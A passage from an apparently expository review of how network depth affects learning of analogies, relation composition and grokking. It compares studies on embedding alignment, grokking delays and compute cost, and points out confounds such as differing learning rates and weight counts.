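The composition results may not show that the model follows two relations in turn. The standard task has 20 entities, so each group has 90 ordered pairs, and with 10,000 possible labels, almost every pair in a group gets its own label. The last label in a chain then nearly determines the answer. In the example, r4 leads to either a3 or b3, and the starting entity's group determines which. A model could therefore answer without identifying the entity in the middle. This is an inference from the task's design, but it could explain why one layer was enough.

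The analogy test is also small. Twenty entities give only ten analogical facts, so reserving a tenth for testing leaves one question per run, and the researchers averaged three runs. The order in which the abilities appeared is more convincing because it recurred in many versions of the task.

### Embeddings that align before analogies work

Minegishi and colleagues also examined the embeddings, the vectors that represent entities at the model's input. They measured how far apart counterparts were using the Dirichlet energy,

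E = Σ |h_i − h_i′|²,

where h_i is the embedding of an entity, h_i′ is that of its counterpart, and the sum runs over all such pairs. If an entity at (0, 0) has a counterpart that moves from (3, 4) to (1, 0), that pair's contribution falls from 25 to 1.

The energy fell substantially before the model began to answer unseen analogies correctly. Attention from f to the entity before it also tended to increase before the answers improved. As accuracy rose, the step from each entity to its counterpart became more nearly parallel to the embedding of f. The model could then find the answer by addition:

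counterpart ≈ entity + f.

The same direction works for every pair, as it does for king/queen and man/woman when the abstraction score is high.

These measurements show that the changes occur together or in sequence, but not that alignment causes the model to answer correctly. Minegishi and colleagues say that stronger interventions are still needed. The energy also depends on the length of the embeddings, so doubling every embedding would quadruple the energy without changing the alignment.

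One layer is enough for these analogies because training has already organized the embeddings. The layer only has to copy information about the entity to the position of f and add the two vectors. The model learns the correspondence gradually during training, so it doesn't have to work it out for each question through two successive comparisons, as the form "A is to B as C is to D" might suggest.

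A pretrained language model can't prepare in this way for relations that first appear in its prompt. Minegishi and colleagues gave the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models prompts describing two small groups with matching relations. The energy fell in the later layers, and the correct answer's probability under the logit lens rose at about the same point. In the smaller model, the two groups were weakly aligned at layer 7 and clearly aligned at layer 21. Llama models gave similar results.

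An alignment that developed over training steps in the small model therefore developed across layers in Gemma 2. The experiment used fully trained models, so it doesn't show when they acquired this ability or whether deeper models acquire it sooner.

### More layers in the analogy task

When Minegishi and colleagues varied the size of their small model, composition improved steadily with both width and number of layers, but analogy did not. Models with vectors of 64 numbers almost never learned analogy. Those with 128 or 256 were more likely to learn it, but increasing the width to 512 made learning harder again. Deeper models could also do worse at analogy than shallower ones.

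All the models in this comparison used the same learning rate. When the researchers tried other rates for the deeper models, those models also reached high accuracy on analogies, so the poor results don't show that extra layers prevent a model from learning them. In theory, the best learning rate often falls as depth increases, so a rate that suits shallow models may be too high for deeper ones.

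Retuning showed that deeper models can learn the relation, but not whether they learn it in more or fewer steps than a shallow model with its own best learning rate. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, also had a strong effect. The model learned analogies sooner with moderate values of 0.01 and 0.1, but with a value of 1 it learned only compositions. Comparing depths at a single combination of settings can therefore favour whichever depth those settings suit.

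### Grokking at different depths

Studies of grokking measure learning time more directly, although they mostly use modular arithmetic, which tests new combinations of familiar numbers. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained fully connected networks to add numbers modulo 97, using 20% of the 9,409 possible pairs. They defined the grokking delay as the number of steps between reaching 99% accuracy on those pairs and reaching 99% on the rest.

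With two layers, four of five runs generalized, after an average delay of 72,000 steps. With four layers, no run generalized. With eight layers, three of five runs generalized, after an average delay of 33,333 steps. The two-layer average is higher only because one run had a delay of 210,000 steps. The other three that generalized averaged 26,000.

The averages also leave out runs that had not generalized by step 400,000. The median can include them, because we only need to know that they were slower than the others. The median of all five runs is 32,000 steps for two layers and 48,000 for eight, which reverses the order given by the averages.

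The eight-layer network differed from the others in several ways:

- It had residual connections and normalization, which rescales the activations before each block.
- Its layers had 512 units instead of 256.
- Training limited the size of the gradient.
- Each of its eight "layers" was a block with two weight matrices.

If all those matrices are 512 by 512, the network has about 32 times as many weights between its hidden units as the two-layer network.

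The failure at four layers also depended on the settings. Manir and Rupa first suggest that these networks got stuck in a memorized solution, but later conclude that weight decay at the same settings was too strong for the network to memorize the training pairs. With 512 units, a higher learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay, all five four-layer runs generalized, after an average delay of 45,600 steps. With half the original weight decay, all three runs generalized, after an average of 25,333 steps. Some runs also succeeded at the original width, learning rate and weight decay with a different activation function.

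*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) trained transformers with one, two and four layers on multiplication modulo 97. They first exceeded 95% accuracy on unseen pairs at steps 5,000, 3,700 and 3,600, respectively. The deeper networks appeared to learn faster, but each depth had only one run, and the difference is no larger than the variation among one-layer runs in the paper's other experiments. There, the standard one-layer network took between 3,700 and 6,400 steps, and even runs with the same random seed took 5,000, 5,900 and 6,400 steps in different experiments.

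Golwala also tracked the layer just before the output, using the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them. The signal was a rise in this ratio to 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. It came 800, 300 and 400 steps before generalization in the networks with one, two and four layers, respectively. These figures are a poor basis for comparing depths, because the signal can't come before step 3,000. The four-layer network generalized at step 3,600, so its lead could not have exceeded 600 steps.

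Deeper networks learned more slowly in *Deep Grokking*, where Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) trained fully connected networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers on handwritten digits. With 5,000 training images, accuracy on both training and test images rose later in deeper networks. With 7,000 images, the 4-layer network generalized without much delay. Test accuracy in the deeper networks rose in two stages, and both came later with 12 layers than with 8.

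Fan and colleagues also fitted linear probes to every layer of the 12-layer network. As the network's test accuracy rose, probe accuracy rose at all layers. Deeper networks also had longer tunnels. With 5,000 images, activations were compressed below the researchers' cutoff in the last layer of the 4-layer network, the last 3 layers of the 8-layer network and the last 6 layers of the 12-layer network. Fan and colleagues suggest that longer tunnels may contribute to the delay.

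Their starting weights may also explain it. They made these weights 8 times their normal size to produce grokking. If we ignore the offsets, this multiplies the initial output of a network using max(0, x) by 8 for every layer, or about 4,100 times for 4 layers and 69 billion times for 12. Kumar and colleagues found that a larger output scale can lengthen the delay, so the deeper networks may have generalized later because of their starting scale, not because extra layers are harmful in general.

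In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) varied transformers from 2 to 10 layers while keeping the number of weights roughly constant. They tested whether they could predict the model size at which grokking begins from how quickly models memorize random labels and how quickly they generalize on modular division. They could identify both the predicted size and the actual one in only 2 of 25 cases, which combined five depths with five versions of the task, so they call the results on depth inconclusive.

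Their main experiments, on two-layer models of different widths, show why a long grokking delay doesn't always mean slow learning. Larger models both memorized and generalized faster, but the time to memorize fell more steeply than the time to generalize. For example, a small model might memorize and generalize at epoch 100, while a large one memorizes at epoch 10 and generalizes at epoch 50. The large model learns the rule earlier, even though it has a delay of 40 epochs and the small one has none.

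| Study | Task | Networks | Result | What changed besides depth | Unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manir and Rupa | Addition modulo 97 | Fully connected, 2, 4 and 8 layers | Mean delay of 72,000 steps with 2 layers and 33,333 with 8 | Residual connections, normalization, width and gradient limit at 8 layers | 1, 5 and 2 of 5 |
| Golwala | Multiplication modulo 97 | Transformers, 1, 2 and 4 layers | Generalization at steps 5,000, 3,700 and 3,600 | Number of weights | None, with one run per depth |
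| Fan and colleagues | Handwritten digits | Fully connected, 4, 8 and 12 layers | Later with more layers | Number of weights and scale of the initial output | None reported |
| Song and Ye | Division modulo five primes | Transformers, 2 to 10 layers | Inconclusive | Width, to keep the number of weights similar | 23 of 25 cases lacked a usable comparison |

### Fewer steps can take more computation

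A deeper network can learn in fewer steps and still use more computation. If every layer in Golwala's transformers uses about the same computation per step, multiplying steps by layers gives a rough measure of the total.

| Layers | Steps to generalize | Steps × layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 3,700 | 7,400 |
| 4 | 3,600 | 14,400 |

The one-layer network took the most steps but used the least computation. Its advantage in computation is also less likely to be due to chance, because even the slowest one-layer run, at 6,400 steps, used less computation by this measure than the two-layer run.

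The calculation is different when the total number of weights stays constant. Petty and colleagues estimate the number of operations needed to process a token as

C = 2N + 2Lnk,

where N is the number of weights, L the number of layers, n the length of the text in tokens, and k the width of the attention part. Suppose a model has 374 million weights and 24 layers, and n and k are both 1,024. The second term then adds only about 7% to the first. Dividing the same weights among more layers therefore adds few operations.

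Extra depth can still add a lot of time, because each layer needs the output of the one before it. Petty and colleagues found that the time per training step grew linearly with the number of layers. A deep model could therefore need fewer steps than a shallow one, and about as many operations per step, but still take longer to train.

Kohli and colleagues showed with recurrent-depth models that more computation per step doesn't always mean longer training. The number of steps is informative when training data are limited, as long as each step uses the same number of new examples, but it can be misleading on its own when computing time is limited.

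### Which comparisons isolate depth?

Adding ordinary layers to a network increases the number of weights unless the layers are made narrower. Petty and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of depth in language models, because they held the total number of weights and the attention part constant and repeated their main comparisons five times. Their feed-forward parts still became narrower as depth increased. Their main results are for accuracy after a fixed amount of training, so only the matched checkpoints give evidence about learning speed.

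Golwala kept the width and training settings constant, so the deeper networks had more weights, which alone could explain faster learning. Among Song and Ye's two-layer models, those with twice as many weights took slightly less than half as long to generalize. Fan and colleagues also kept the width constant in their digit experiment, but they used unusually large starting weights, which had a greater effect in deeper networks. Minegishi and colleagues tested depth at only one learning rate in their initial comparison, and Manir and Rupa changed too many things at once in their eight-layer experiment to isolate the effect of depth.

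Passing through the same layers repeatedly adds depth without changing the network's width or number of weights. Petty and colleagues suggest this as another way to control for size, and Kohli and colleagues tried it on a relational task. Their model learned to chain facts sooner with more passes, which is good evidence that more sequential computation can make a network learn a chain of relations earlier. However, repeated passes also reuse the same stored facts, which an ordinary network with more layers can't do. Their ordinary transformer failed at the task, so the result doesn't carry over to ordinary networks with more layers.
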